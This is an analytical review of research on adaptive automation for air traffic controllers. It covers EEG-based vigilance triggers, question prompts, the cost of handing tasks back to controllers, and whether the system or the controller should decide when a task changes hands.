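*A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) separates engagement, the effort a person puts into a task, from arousal, the body's readiness to respond. Both mind wandering and giving up on a task involve low engagement. But mind wandering, which often occurs in unstimulating work, goes with low arousal, while people who give up because a task seems impossible tend to have high arousal. Heart measures could help tell the two apart when an engagement index cannot.

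This division supports giving work to people whose minds wander. Dehais and colleagues cite a driving study in which an entertaining extra task helped people stay engaged over a long period. But the division doesn't fully solve the controller's problem, because someone who has slept badly and someone who is bored may both have low arousal. Dehais and colleagues recommend also considering the time of day and how long the person has been working. A controller who becomes drowsy at four in the morning, near the end of a long stretch, is more likely to need rest than one who becomes drowsy after twenty quiet minutes in the afternoon.

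CODA's assistant can take over routine tasks from a tired controller, but she must stay at the screen, watch for conflicts and remain responsible for the aircraft. When traffic is light, those routine tasks may be most of her work. Taking them away doesn't let her rest, because she still has to watch a nearly still display while sleepy. An exhausted controller in a quiet sector needs a colleague to take her place, and controllers in CODA's workshops suggested that the system alert a supervisor. Automated relief makes more sense when she is both tired and busy, which is the condition in the paper's table.

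When the cause of a controller's drowsiness is unclear, the system could return one harmless task. If she does it promptly and her alertness improves for more than a few minutes, boredom was probably the main problem. If she is slow or soon becomes drowsy again, the system should call for a replacement instead of returning more work. Her response in the first minute or two would reveal little, because a message and a change of task can briefly rouse an exhausted person too.

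## What happened when controllers were given work back as their vigilance fell?

MINIMA, a research project funded by the European Union, tested giving controllers more to do as their vigilance fell. The team built a program, the Vigilance and Attention Controller, that estimates a controller's vigilance from EEG, tracks where they look and reduces the automation when vigilance drops. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, by Gianluca Di Flumeri and colleagues, describes the test, in which 14 professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service worked in a simulator at the University of Bologna.

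The simulation used data from Munich airport, with about 30 arrivals an hour on each of two runways, as well as departures. Each 45-minute scenario contained about 100 aircraft. Software planned the landing sequence and sent arriving aircraft instructions to descend and slow down. The controllers only had to monitor the traffic and step in for conflicts or emergencies, so they had little to do despite the heavy traffic. A trigger based on the number of aircraft would therefore never have returned any tasks to them.

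Each controller completed two scenarios in random order. In the fixed scenario, automation stayed at its highest level. In the adaptive scenario, the program checked the controller's vigilance every five minutes and set automation to high or low accordingly. The controllers had practised with both levels in an earlier session but learned the purpose of the study only at the end.

### What the controllers got back

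| Part of the work | High automation | Low automation | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting aircraft | Automatic | By hand | Task returned |
| Speed and height instructions | Software sent them, and the controller could add more | By hand | Task returned |
| Conflicts predicted within 60 seconds | System solved them | System highlighted the aircraft, and the controller had to act | Task returned, with a prompt |
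| Lost separation, or aircraft off their path or schedule | System corrected them | System highlighted the aircraft, and the controller had to act | Task returned, with a prompt |
| Messages from the system | No response needed | Response needed | Task added |
| Sector | Normal size | Larger | More traffic to handle |
| Aircraft the controller had not looked at | No prompt | Highlighted after flying 1.5 nautical miles without a look | Prompt |
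| Spacing between aircraft lined up to land | Hidden | Shown | Extra information |
| Questions about the traffic | None | On the screen | Invented task |

Under low automation, controllers therefore got decisions and actions back, along with more help finding and analysing information. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in about 22 seconds, so the highlighting could start soon after a controller stopped looking at the aircraft.

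### How the program judged vigilance

Before the two scenarios, each controller watched highly automated traffic for 15 minutes while the software calibrated itself. After three minutes, an experimenter asked how many aircraft were under the controller's control, and after five minutes asked for the altitude of the lowest aircraft approaching the runway. The controllers knew to expect two questions during the 15 minutes, so they could relax after the second.

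The software treated the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low vigilance. For each controller, it learned which features of the EEG distinguished the two periods. It then produced an index, averaged over 30 seconds, that was near 1 when brain activity resembled the first period and near 0 when it resembled the last.

The program switched to low automation if vigilance had been mostly low during the previous five minutes, and raised automation again if vigilance had been mostly high. Assuming that "mostly" means more than half the time, the program would respond to a sudden and lasting drop in vigilance after two and a half to seven and a half minutes. Up to seven aircraft could land in that time.

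### Results

| Measure | Fixed scenario | Adaptive scenario | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vigilance index | 0.42 | 0.51 | p = 0.0023 |
| Share of time in low vigilance | 0.60 | 0.39 | p = 0.002 |
| Drop in the index from the first five minutes to the last five | 49.9% | 21.4% | Not tested |
| Time to first look at a new aircraft | Longer | Shorter | p = 0.045 |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 | p = 0.034 |
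| Overall NASA-TLX workload | 38 | 43 | Not significant |
| Mind wandering, by questionnaire | Slightly more | Slightly less | Not significant |

Controllers' vigilance was low for about 27 minutes of a 45-minute scenario with fixed automation and about 18 minutes with adaptive automation. They tended to rate the adaptive scenario as more demanding but less frustrating, although none of the differences in their ratings was significant.

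Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues (2018) describe the participants slightly differently in the project's own report, *Evaluation Results*, counting 15 volunteers and analysing 13. They excluded one volunteer because software crashes had disrupted the training session, and a late substitute who had no time to finish. With 13 people and a different statistical test, the difference in mean vigilance only just reached significance (p = 0.042), while the difference in time spent in low vigilance remained clear (p = 0.0027).

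Crashes also cut two of the adaptive runs short, at 31 and 37 minutes. Vigilance tended to fall as the scenarios went on, so losing the final minutes probably inflated the adaptive average. But two shortened runs could account for only a small part of the difference.

Giving controllers work back slowed the decline in their vigilance but did not stop it. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the recordings of ten of the controllers with a revised index, which fell significantly from the beginning to the end of both scenarios.

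### Did the index measure alertness?

The strongest results come from the same index that controlled the automation. In MINIMA, controllers got work back when the index fell, so anything about low automation that raised the index would have raised its average, whether or not the controllers were better prepared to notice a problem.

The index may have risen only because low automation put questions about traffic on the screen. During calibration, the experimenters asked questions in the first five minutes to raise vigilance, so the software may have partly learned to recognise a person answering questions about traffic.

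Hand movements might also explain the main result, because the controllers used the mouse more at low automation, and moving the hands changes brain activity recorded near the middle of the head. For this reason, Sebastiani and colleagues left out the electrodes in that area, including two that the original index had used. They reported how the revised index changed within each scenario, but not whether its average differed between scenarios, so it is unclear whether the main result would hold without those electrodes.

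There is also some doubt about what the software learned in calibration. The engagement index described earlier rises with beta activity and falls with theta. In MINIMA's preliminary trials with five controllers, beta tended to rise and theta to fall towards the end of a run, which would push the index up when vigilance was supposedly low. The software could still distinguish the first five minutes of a 20-minute run from the last five with about 82% accuracy, because it learns whatever pattern separates them. But many things besides vigilance change over 20 minutes, and nobody compared how well the controllers noticed events in the two periods.

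Sebastiani and colleagues compared a similar index with reaction times in a separate laboratory test, in which 13 students pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared. Reactions were slower when the index was lower, as expected, but the correlation was weak (R = −0.24). After allowing for stable differences between people, the index accounted for only about 6% of the variation in reaction time. This suggests that the index contains some information about vigilance, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular controller is alert.

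If the index picked out real lapses, controllers should have been slower to look at new aircraft when the index was low, even in the fixed scenario, where the automation never changed. Di Flumeri and colleagues found no such difference. They attributed this to the unchanging scenario, but by their own measure the controllers' vigilance had changed. The sample was small, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

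### What the eyes add

Gaze data could have provided independent evidence of vigilance, because the EEG index doesn't use them. The controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive scenario. However, low automation highlighted aircraft they had not looked at, and a person may glance at a flashing label without being more alert. The controllers also looked at the southern airspace more often, but the larger sector made them responsible for more of it.

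The published times need correcting. Di Flumeri and colleagues give averages of four to five seconds, but these figures and their standard deviations match the number of fixations per second in the project's report, apart from rounding. The report's own figures for the time to first look are much larger:

| Scenario | When the index was low | When the index was high |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 390 | 354 |
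| Adaptive | 378 | 249 |

Berberian and colleagues give no unit for these averages, but their worked example uses seconds. If the averages are also in seconds, controllers took between four and six and a half minutes. These times don't necessarily reflect neglect, because aircraft started outside the airspace where the controllers were working. Nearly all of the improvement came when the index was high in the adaptive scenario. Low automation tended to produce those periods, so the highlighting and the larger sector may often have been active during them.

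The number of fixations is even harder to interpret. The team described frequent fixations as a sign of activity, and therefore of vigilance, but also argued that fewer fixations could mean more careful looking, which fits the result. The difference is also tiny. The team divided the number of fixations by the total time spent fixating, so 4.6 and 4.3 per second correspond to average fixations of about 0.22 and 0.23 seconds, but the database recorded times only to the nearest second.

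### Which change helped, and did its timing matter?

Even if the controllers really were more alert, the experiment can't show which part of the package was responsible. They may have benefited from giving instructions themselves, solving conflicts or having a larger sector. The highlighting or the questions might also have been enough. These explanations would lead to different designs, because controllers can be prompted without taking any tasks back from the automation.

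It is also unclear whether using EEG to time the changes helped, because no group received the same changes at times unrelated to their vigilance. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge this and expect random switching would also have slowed the decline, though less effectively. That is plausible, but in the 1996 engine-monitoring experiment a fixed schedule worked about as well as one based on each person's performance. If the same were true here, controllers could get the benefit without wearing electrodes.

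The team could test whether the timing matters by pairing the controllers. The first member of each pair would get work back when their own index fell, and the second would get it back at the same times, regardless of their own index. Both would spend the same time at low automation, so any advantage for the first member would come from the timing, provided the team measured that advantage with something other than the index.

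(Four of the researchers worked for BrainSigns, the company that developed and patented the method behind the index. That doesn't invalidate the results, but it is a reason to want a test by another team.)

### Could the controllers catch a failure?

Controllers need to stay alert so that they notice when the automation goes wrong. Di Flumeri and colleagues write that they could not measure performance, because controllers have nothing to do under full automation and so produce no actions to score. Their study therefore provides no evidence that adaptive automation helped controllers detect failures.

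Berberian and colleagues explain that each scenario contained one deliberate loss of separation, which they expected controllers to prevent more often in the adaptive scenario. A single event gave them only a limited measure, but adding more would have made the simulation less realistic. They kept such events rare because people are most likely to fall out of the loop when automation almost always works.

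With 13 controllers and one event per scenario, the study could detect only a very large effect. For the usual two-sided test to reach significance, at least six controllers would have had to prevent the loss only in the adaptive scenario, and none only in the fixed one. Some controllers also thought that aircraft were ignoring their instructions. The team checked the recordings and found that the system had carried out every instruction, but a person who doubts that an instruction will work may not bother to give it.

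The team showed that its vigilance index was higher on average when the automation adapted to it. This is encouraging, but the index needs better validation before anyone can equate it with a controller's readiness to act. *Keeping an eagle eye on automation*, a summary by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which oversaw the project's funding, goes beyond this evidence when it says the program identified falls in vigilance and raised it again.

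The same changes may not work in a quiet sector. At Munich, taking back speed and height instructions gave a controller something to do every minute or so. In a sector with seven aircraft, she might give only a handful of instructions in half an hour. Enlarging the sector might then be the most useful change, since it brings in more aircraft. Control centres already do something similar when they combine sectors in quiet hours.

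### Asking questions instead of returning control

If a quiet sector contains too little real work, the system could give controllers artificial tasks. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) of Delft University of Technology tried to engage people by asking them about the traffic while the automation controlled it. Researchers normally use such questions to measure situation awareness, but these were meant to improve it.

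The eight participants were students and staff, none of them professional controllers. They supervised a simplified high-altitude sector that ran at twice normal speed, with about 12 aircraft present at a time. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar display. Participants had 30 seconds to answer, and a counter showed how many they had got right and wrong.

The experiment compared two sets of questions. The easier set covered perception and comprehension, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. The harder set covered comprehension and projection, such as whether one aircraft needed to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third. Each participant did eight runs of 11 minutes. In four of them, the automation failed after seven minutes, an alarm sounded, the questions stopped and the participant took over, having supervised for a total of either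 7 or 29 minutes.

One minute after the failure, participants rated their workload lower if they had been answering the harder questions (F(1,7) = 6.784, p = 0.035). The increase in workload was smallest when they had answered the harder questions during the longer period of supervision. But question difficulty did not significantly affect how well they controlled the traffic afterwards.

The smaller jump in workload is weak evidence that participants were better prepared to take over. Kim's earlier thesis on the same experiment, *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller’s Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, predicted that harder questions would make the jump smaller by raising workload during supervision, and a person can be busy before a takeover without being better prepared for it. Participants also rated their workload five times in each run, which gave several chances for one comparison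 to come out significant.

More importantly, every participant answered questions, so the experiment can compare harder questions with easier ones but can't show that either is better than none. It also didn't test whether questions help people notice a failure on their own, because the alarm announced each one.

The experiment was a fairly mild test of boredom. Pauses between runs broke up the 29 minutes of supervision, and each run had ten conflicts for the automation to solve. The automation also failed four times in under an hour and a half, so participants had good reason to stay on guard. Kim noticed that experienced participants began to predict how many failures remained.

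### Real tasks and invented ones

Invented questions have some practical advantages. A wrong answer does no direct harm, whereas a missed conflict might. The system can ask questions however few aircraft there are, and it can ask about an aircraft the controller has neglected. It can also score the answers. One question every 100 seconds would give it 36 answers an hour, far more than the number of real events in a quiet sector.

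But people can answer a question without learning much. Participants in the Delft experiment took longer to answer the harder questions and got about as many right as with the easier ones. Four of the eight participants found some of the harder questions ambiguous, and some guessed. Someone who guesses the answers to four yes-or-no questions has nearly a one-in-three chance of getting at least three right, so a few good scores are weak evidence that someone was paying attention.

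Questions can also distract controllers from the traffic. To say how many aircraft are on a route, a controller has to stop what she was checking and count. If the answer doesn't affect her next decision, she may soon see the questions as a nuisance and do the minimum. Participants in Delft found the questions more annoying after an early failure, probably because they were already watching the automation closely and didn't want to be interrupted.

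A real task gives a controller reasons to understand the traffic. If she tells one aircraft to descend below another, she has to consider both paths, and she will probably check whether the instruction worked. She also practises the skill she would need if the automation failed. Kim and colleagues recognised that their tool differed from a real task, and doubted that it belonged in a working control room. It distracted people, did not help them understand the automation and gave them no practice in controlling aircraft. They thought it might be more useful in training, where questions could direct a student's attention while the automation demonstrated the work.

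The comparison also depends on why manual work improves monitoring, if it does. Questions could interrupt a controller's routine, and questions about the right aircraft could refresh her picture of the traffic. But ordinary questions about traffic would not show her how much the automation misses.

Some participants in Delft did find questions useful when the questions drew attention to aircraft that would later be in conflict. This suggests a compromise in which the system asks the controller how she would solve an approaching conflict before it shows its own solution. She would have to make a real decision and could notice when the software's choice looked wrong, while the automation remained ready to act. Neither experiment tested this, and it would work only when there is a conflict to ask about. At other times, the system could ask where an aircraft she hasn't checked for several minutes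 will be in ten minutes.

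## What does it cost a controller to take a task back?

At three o'clock on the imagined afternoon shift, the list of conflicts disappears and the controller has to search for them herself. She can't do this properly from the first second:

| Step | What takes time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | Finishing a radio call, reading the message | She misses the message, and nobody is searching |
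| Rebuilding the picture | Checking routes, heights and instructions still in progress | She overlooks an aircraft or misreads what it is about to do |
| Recalling the procedure | Deciding where to start and which pairs to compare | She skips a check that the machine used to make |
| Acting | Choosing an instruction, giving it and checking the reply | She works from an outdated picture and creates a new conflict |

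### When one controller relieves another

The nearest everyday equivalent to taking a task back is relieving another controller. In *En Route Operational Errors*, Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008) use a model by European researchers to describe how this should go. The incoming controller recalls what the sector usually looks like, reads the latest notices, and watches the radar and the colleague at work. During the spoken briefing she works out the colleague's plan, then imagines what will happen if it continues. If she sees a conflict that the colleague didn't mention, they decide whether to resolve it before or after the handover. She adopts the plan as her own only after these steps.

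If the traffic looks familiar, a controller taking over from a colleague may also rely on her own impression of it and not ask what the colleague intended. She then takes charge without knowing, for example, that one aircraft has to turn within ten minutes, and nothing seems wrong until the turn is due.

Bailey and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1,965 errors at American en route centres between 2001 and 2004. In 1,375 of them, investigators had recorded that the controller failed to detect, understand or project something on the radar display. About 18% of these came in the controller's first ten minutes at the position, and 12% came between 40 and 50 minutes. The difference is weak evidence, because sessions shorter than 40 minutes could not add errors to the later period.

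The details of the briefings are more useful, though few reports contained any. Reviewers could identify a specific fault in the briefing for only 37 errors, just over half of them in the first ten minutes. In those minutes, incoming controllers did not use information from the briefing in nine cases, and outgoing controllers left something out in five. If that pattern holds more widely, a controller taking a task back will need both the machine's last list of conflicts and time to think about it.

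A controller who takes a task back from a machine has been at the screen all along, which gives her a head start over a colleague arriving from a break. But she can't question the machine as she could a person. EUROCONTROL's *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* (2004) advises the outgoing controller to stay available for a few minutes to clear up doubts. A machine could similarly keep its list available on request.

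### Stepping in when automation misses a conflict

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, timed 204 students in Western Australia as they dealt with conflicts that automation had missed. The students worked a simulated sector with about eight aircraft at a time, accepting aircraft, handing them on and keeping them apart.

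Half of the participants had a higher degree of automation, which found conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft in each pair up 1,000 feet. The other half had a lower degree, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely. These participants had to judge which pairs needed action. The three half-hour runs included 30 conflicts. The automation missed the same six in both groups, and the display still showed it as active.

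The two groups resolved a similar share of the missed conflicts (p = 0.14), but participants with less automation were 12.1 seconds faster on average (d = 0.46), meaning a random participant from that group would be faster than one from the other group about 63% of the time. Two airliners flying head-on could get 3 nautical miles closer in 12 seconds, though most conflicting aircraft converge more slowly because they approach at an angle.

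This is probably because participants with less automation had been judging pairs of aircraft throughout, so their understanding of the traffic needed less rebuilding. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so this remains a guess. Trust may also have contributed, since the group with more automation trusted it considerably more (d = 0.95) and perhaps checked less. The faster group also raised more false alarms about pairs that would have passed safely (d = 0.63).

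The result agrees with a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that more automation makes routine work easier and recovery from failure worse. Jamieson and Skraaning, however, doubt that the meta-analysis's method of ranking degrees of automation can support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness.

### Could the system tell who will struggle?

Every three minutes, the simulation paused and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues used the last two ratings before each missed conflict to predict what the person would do about it:

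| Rating one point above the person's own average | Odds of resolving the missed conflict |
|---|---|
| Workload | Lower by a factor of 1.75 |
| Fatigue | Lower by a factor of 1.40 |
| Trust | Higher by a factor of 1.36 |
| Engagement | No significant change |

These are odds, so the change in probability is smaller than it sounds. Someone who would normally resolve 80% of missed conflicts has odds of 4 to 1. One extra point of workload reduces those odds to about 2.3 to 1, or 70%. When the researchers pooled the two groups, none of the ratings predicted how quickly people responded.

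Such ratings are not yet dependable enough for a system to use them to avoid returning tasks at bad moments. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), the same four researchers tested 102 people with the higher degree of automation. Rising trust made people slower, by nearly ten seconds per point among those who already trusted the automation most. Rising fatigue made the less tired participants faster, and workload had no effect. The 2025 experiment did not reproduce the trust or fatigue results.

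Griffiths and colleagues note that the later participants reported more fatigue and workload, which could explain some of the difference. Chance could also explain some of it, because the team tested four ratings against two outcomes in several ways. The workload result is the easiest to believe, since a busy person has less attention to spare for an unexpected conflict, but it appeared in only one of the two experiments.

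### A planned return is easier than a failure

When automation misses a conflict, the controller gets no warning and can't choose when to take over. She may not notice the miss at all, and if she does, she has just seen that the automation is unreliable. In a planned return, the system still works and announces the change. It can wait for a quiet minute, show her what it was tracking and leave an alarm running as a backup.

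In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) tested professional controllers in Toulouse for 24 minutes. For the first eight minutes, the controllers had several extra tools, including a conflict solver that made small speed changes to separate conflicting aircraft. They then worked without the tools for eight minutes. When the tools came back, they were faulty, and the conflict solver marked aircraft as dealt with when it had done nothing.

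The middle phase resembles a planned return, except that traffic stayed heavy, with more than fifteen aircraft and up to three conflicts at once. The last phase is worse than having no tool, because the controller has to find the conflict and also disbelieve what the screen shows. The team scored performance using an expert's ratings and the controllers' answers to a question that popped up every minute, so the scores don't show how long anyone took to resume searching for conflicts.

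The 12-second difference in the Australian experiment shouldn't be used to design planned returns, because it includes the time people took to notice that anything was wrong, which a clear message would mostly remove. The participants also never took over the whole task, because the automation went on handling later conflicts. The direction of the result probably does apply to planned returns, so a controller who has kept making some of the judgements herself should need less time to catch up. The workload result, which favours returning a task when she has attention to spare, may also apply, though this is less certain. The trust results are the least useful here, since trust matters most when nobody tells her to check.

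### How the system presents the handover

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested two features of handovers with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators did four tasks at once on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in ten-minute blocks. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress. It moved a task to the machine when the estimate rose above an upper threshold, and moved a task back to the aviator when the estimate fell below a lower one.

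In half the blocks, the software made these changes itself. In the other half, it suggested a change by recolouring a switch, and the aviator decided whether to make it. A panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds in half the blocks of each kind and was hidden in the rest.

| Average score | Panel hidden, software switches | Panel hidden, aviator switches | Panel shown, software switches | Panel shown, aviator switches |
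|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Comprehension was clearly better when the aviators made the switches themselves (p < 0.001), although perception was somewhat worse. One comprehension question asked which tasks the machine had recently been doing, which is easier to answer for someone who has just pressed the switch. Part of the gain may therefore come from the aviators remembering their own actions rather than understanding the tasks better.

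The averages Vogl and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that the panel raised workload and harmed projection, or their recommendation to hide it by default. Projection was much better with the panel. So was multitasking efficiency, which they had reversed in their analysis so that a higher number meant more workload. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed, and only comprehension was better with the panel hidden. On these figures, explaining a handover looks more helpful than harmful, but the evidence is shaky because one example of a projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which has little to do with flying.

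The study also doesn't report results for tasks returned to the aviator separately from those for tasks handed to the machine. The difference matters to controllers because they can ignore an explanation of why the machine has taken a task, but they have to act when a task comes back. Controllers have asked for advance notice, which would let them finish a radio call first.

The form of the display may matter as much as the explanation. Morrison summarises work by Ballas, Heitmeyer and Perez on cockpit displays that let people act directly on the objects shown, so they have less to translate between what they want to do and what they see. The change to manual control was generally less disruptive with these displays than with more complicated ones. This suggests marking the aircraft themselves on the radar screen rather than listing their call signs in a separate table.

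### Switching back and forth

If each handover does some harm, the harm adds up when handovers are frequent. The navy's cockpit experiments roughly fit this. Ten-minute cycles did no measurable harm, but more frequent switching hurt performance.

Ten minutes may still be too short for a controller. Resuming a search for conflicts is probably harder than resuming the navy's tracking task, because the controller has to learn what each aircraft is about to do, while a person doing the tracking task only had to see where the marker was and move the stick.

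Frequent switching also makes it harder to remember whose job something is. In another navy experiment, people shared the engine-monitoring task with a machine, and when they noticed a fault, they had to work out whether they or the machine should respond. Their workload rose, even though the machine did part of the job. A controller who has received and lost the same task four times in an hour may face a similar question whenever she sees two aircraft converging. Requiring a wait between switches makes them less frequent, but it also delays help when traffic rises.

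### A lull of twelve minutes

Suppose traffic drops and is forecast to stay light for twelve minutes. The controller needs two minutes to take over the search for conflicts and another two to hand it back to the automation. If the forecast is right, she can start handing it back at minute ten and finish as traffic rises, which leaves eight minutes of settled manual work.

Now suppose the surge arrives early and without notice. She has to give the task back while traffic is already heavy, when two minutes of divided attention are more dangerous. To compare the cases, let each minute of settled work be worth one point, each minute of handover in light traffic cost one, and each minute of handover in heavy traffic cost four. (All of these figures are invented.)

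| Surge arrives | Settled work | Handover in light traffic | Handover in heavy traffic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 12, as forecast | 8 min | 4 min | 0 min | +4 |
| Minute 9 | 7 min | 2 min | 2 min | −3 |
| Minute 5 | 3 min | 2 min | 2 min | −7 |
| Minute 2 | 0 min | 2 min | 2 min | −10 |

Returning the task is a mistake even if the surge comes just three minutes early. The controller still gets almost as much manual work as planned, but the timing of the second handover does the damage. If the surge will arrive either on time or at minute five, returning the task is worthwhile only when the chance of an early surge is below 4 in 11, or about 36%. Even with a perfect forecast, the lull has to last more than eight minutes to justify the return.

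Control centres already plan around the effort of handing over work. *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses*, a set of safety advice, notes that a handover "produces workload of its own". It advises supervisors who expect to split a sector within ten minutes to do so before the handover. By the same logic, an automated system shouldn't return a task to a controller if it is likely to take the task away again soon.

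If the machine has kept searching in the background and can resume at once, there is no second handover. The controller then gets ten minutes of settled work when the forecast is right, and the score rises to +8. If traffic surges at minute five, the score is +1, and only a very early surge does harm. These scores are optimistic, because the machine also needs the controller's current plans. In the Delft experiment on self-complicating decisions, software treated participants' deliberate plans as errors, so a controller might have to explain hers just as the traffic arrives.

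A twelve-minute lull is also too short to match the 1996 engine-monitoring experiment, which provides the evidence for returning tasks. Participants in that experiment had the task for ten minutes. With two minutes of handover at each end, the controller would need a fourteen-minute lull to have it for as long.

### Does the practice pay off later?

A period of manual work that isn't worthwhile on the day might still be worthwhile over a year if it keeps the controller able to work without the machine. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the automation handed control to the crew after faulty speed readings and the aircraft stalled. Investigators listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes. Guidelines now recommend that airline pilots fly by hand regularly.

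Some evidence suggests that manual skill matters at a radar screen too. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, first tested how well people could judge whether two aircraft would conflict. Those with better judgement later stepped in faster and more accurately when automation failed, although much of the variation between people had other causes. But the study compared more skilled people with less skilled ones, so it doesn't show that practice would improve the less skilled or that the more skilled would get worse without it.

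A comparison of the two experiments on missed conflicts suggests that practising by hand beforehand may not help, though neither was designed to test this. The 2025 participants spent an hour judging 560 pairs of aircraft by hand before the main task, and the 2022 participants did not. People using the higher degree of automation were about as fast and as accurate in both experiments. The hour may have tired the 2025 group, which would hide a benefit. Students learning a new task also differ from controllers trying to keep an old skill.

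None of these studies measured how well working controllers can still find conflicts after months with automation, and there seems to be no study that has. Such a study would have to follow two groups of controllers, one that regularly got the task back and one that didn't, and then test both in busy traffic without the automation. Busy traffic matters because a controller who practises only in lulls might go weeks without seeing a difficult conflict, whereas the Australian simulation produced one conflict every three minutes. If the main aim is to retain skill, an hour in a simulator might do more than many short spells in a quiet sector, and it requires no handover in live traffic.

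## Should the system or the controller decide when a task changes hands?

Returning a task is worthwhile only if the lull in traffic lasts and the controller is ready for the work. The system can probably better predict how long the lull will last, because it has the flight plans of aircraft that haven't reached the sector yet. The controller usually knows more about her own readiness, at least while she is alert. Automation is called adaptive if the system decides when a task changes hands and adaptable if the controller does. Designers can also combine the two, for instance by letting the system propose a change that the controller can refuse.

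### What each of them knows

The main argument for letting the system decide is that controllers may not notice when they need a change. A controller whose attention has drifted is in a poor position to judge that she should take back the search for conflicts. Deciding also takes effort, and controllers have little to spare when traffic is heavy.

An experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, included in Morrison's report, gives some support to this argument. Participants did tracking, monitoring and fuel-management tasks for 100 minutes, and in two 20-minute periods they could press a button to automate the tracking. They used the automation for an average of 280 seconds in the first period and 168 seconds in the second, although their fuel errors had more than doubled by then, from 522 to 1,178 gallons. In the first period, the people with the largest fuel errors used the automation more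 often, but in the second, people with large errors seldom used it.

The researchers concluded that fatigue makes people worse at using optional help. Participants reported less energy by the end, but button use varied so much between people that the drop in use wasn't statistically significant. The experiment also studied people who needed relief. In a quiet sector, a controller would have to ask for more work, and a tired person may be even less likely to do that.

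The argument for letting the controller decide is that she knows her plan. Veyrié and colleagues list situations in which even a routine task should stay with her. She may be delaying an instruction to keep her options open, waiting for a pilot to read back an instruction, or settling the terms of an aircraft's transfer with the next sector. An aircraft count doesn't show these situations, which would also be bad times to give her an extra task, however few aircraft she has.

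*Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, an early paper from the CODA project by Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, reports the views of three former controllers. They said the assistant must not interfere with a controller's plan, because no two traffic situations are the same. They also thought that some stress helps controllers work efficiently. A system that took tasks away at the first sign of stress could therefore interrupt a controller who was working well.

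Leaving the decision to the system can also surprise controllers. Johnson warns that people who don't anticipate a change may fail to take over because they expect the automation to handle the situation. If this happens when a task is returned, neither the system nor the controller is doing it.

### Asking first, or acting unless refused

Choosing what triggers a change is separate from choosing who has authority over it. A system can monitor a controller's brain activity and still ask her permission before making a change. A chapter by Hilburn, Molloy, Wong and Parasuraman in Morrison's report makes this distinction, using three kinds of authority that Barnes and Grossman described in 1985. Under "executive logic" the pilot has the final say. Under "emergency logic" the automation acts without waiting for the pilot, and under "automated display logic" it may take over anything that isn't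 critical.

CODA's two active modes fall between leaving the decision to the system and leaving it to the controller. In Proactive-Light, the system asks the controller before acting, while in Proactive-Strong it acts unless the controller refuses. Following a 2024 review by Bernabei and Costantino, Veyrié and colleagues call such a mixture hybrid because either the person or the machine can start a change.

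The two forms have different consequences when the controller doesn't respond, and those consequences also depend on which way the task is moving:

| If the controller doesn't respond | Machine offers to take a task | Machine offers to return a task |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest and confirm | She keeps the task, even if she is overloaded | The machine keeps the task, and she stays uninvolved |
| Act unless refused | The machine takes the task, and she may not realise | The task becomes hers, and perhaps nobody is doing it |

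The system can reasonably take over a task unless the controller refuses, since a busy controller who misses the message still gets relief. But this is a poor way to return the search for conflicts, because a controller whose attention has drifted is the most likely to miss the message, and she would then be responsible for a search she doesn't know she has. It is safer for the system to propose the return and keep searching until she accepts. If she doesn't answer a simple offer in a quiet sector, that is a reason to alert a supervisor.

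CODA's rules for returning tasks are less cautious because they don't require the controller to confirm that she is ready. However, Veyrié and colleagues want every automatic change to be signalled and reversible, and the controller can manually reassign a task to the assistant. The risk is also small because CODA never takes over the search for conflicts. A designer who used the same rule to return that search would need to add a confirmation step.

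### Experiments on who decides

According to the chapter in Morrison's report, many designers in the early 1990s assumed that the operator should control these changes or at least consent to them. They had almost no evidence for this. In *Operator versus computer control of adaptive automation*, Molloy, Wong and colleagues (1993) tried to provide some with five experiments on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the simplified flight simulation used in the engine-monitoring work. The last three compared logics for switching the automation on.

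The team found no evidence that the benefit of a brief return to manual control depended on what triggered it. This makes sense if people gain from doing the task, because the task is the same whoever ordered the change. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The finding is also about triggers, which can differ without giving the person any say. In the 1996 engine-monitoring experiment, for example, the schedule and the performance rule both imposed the return.

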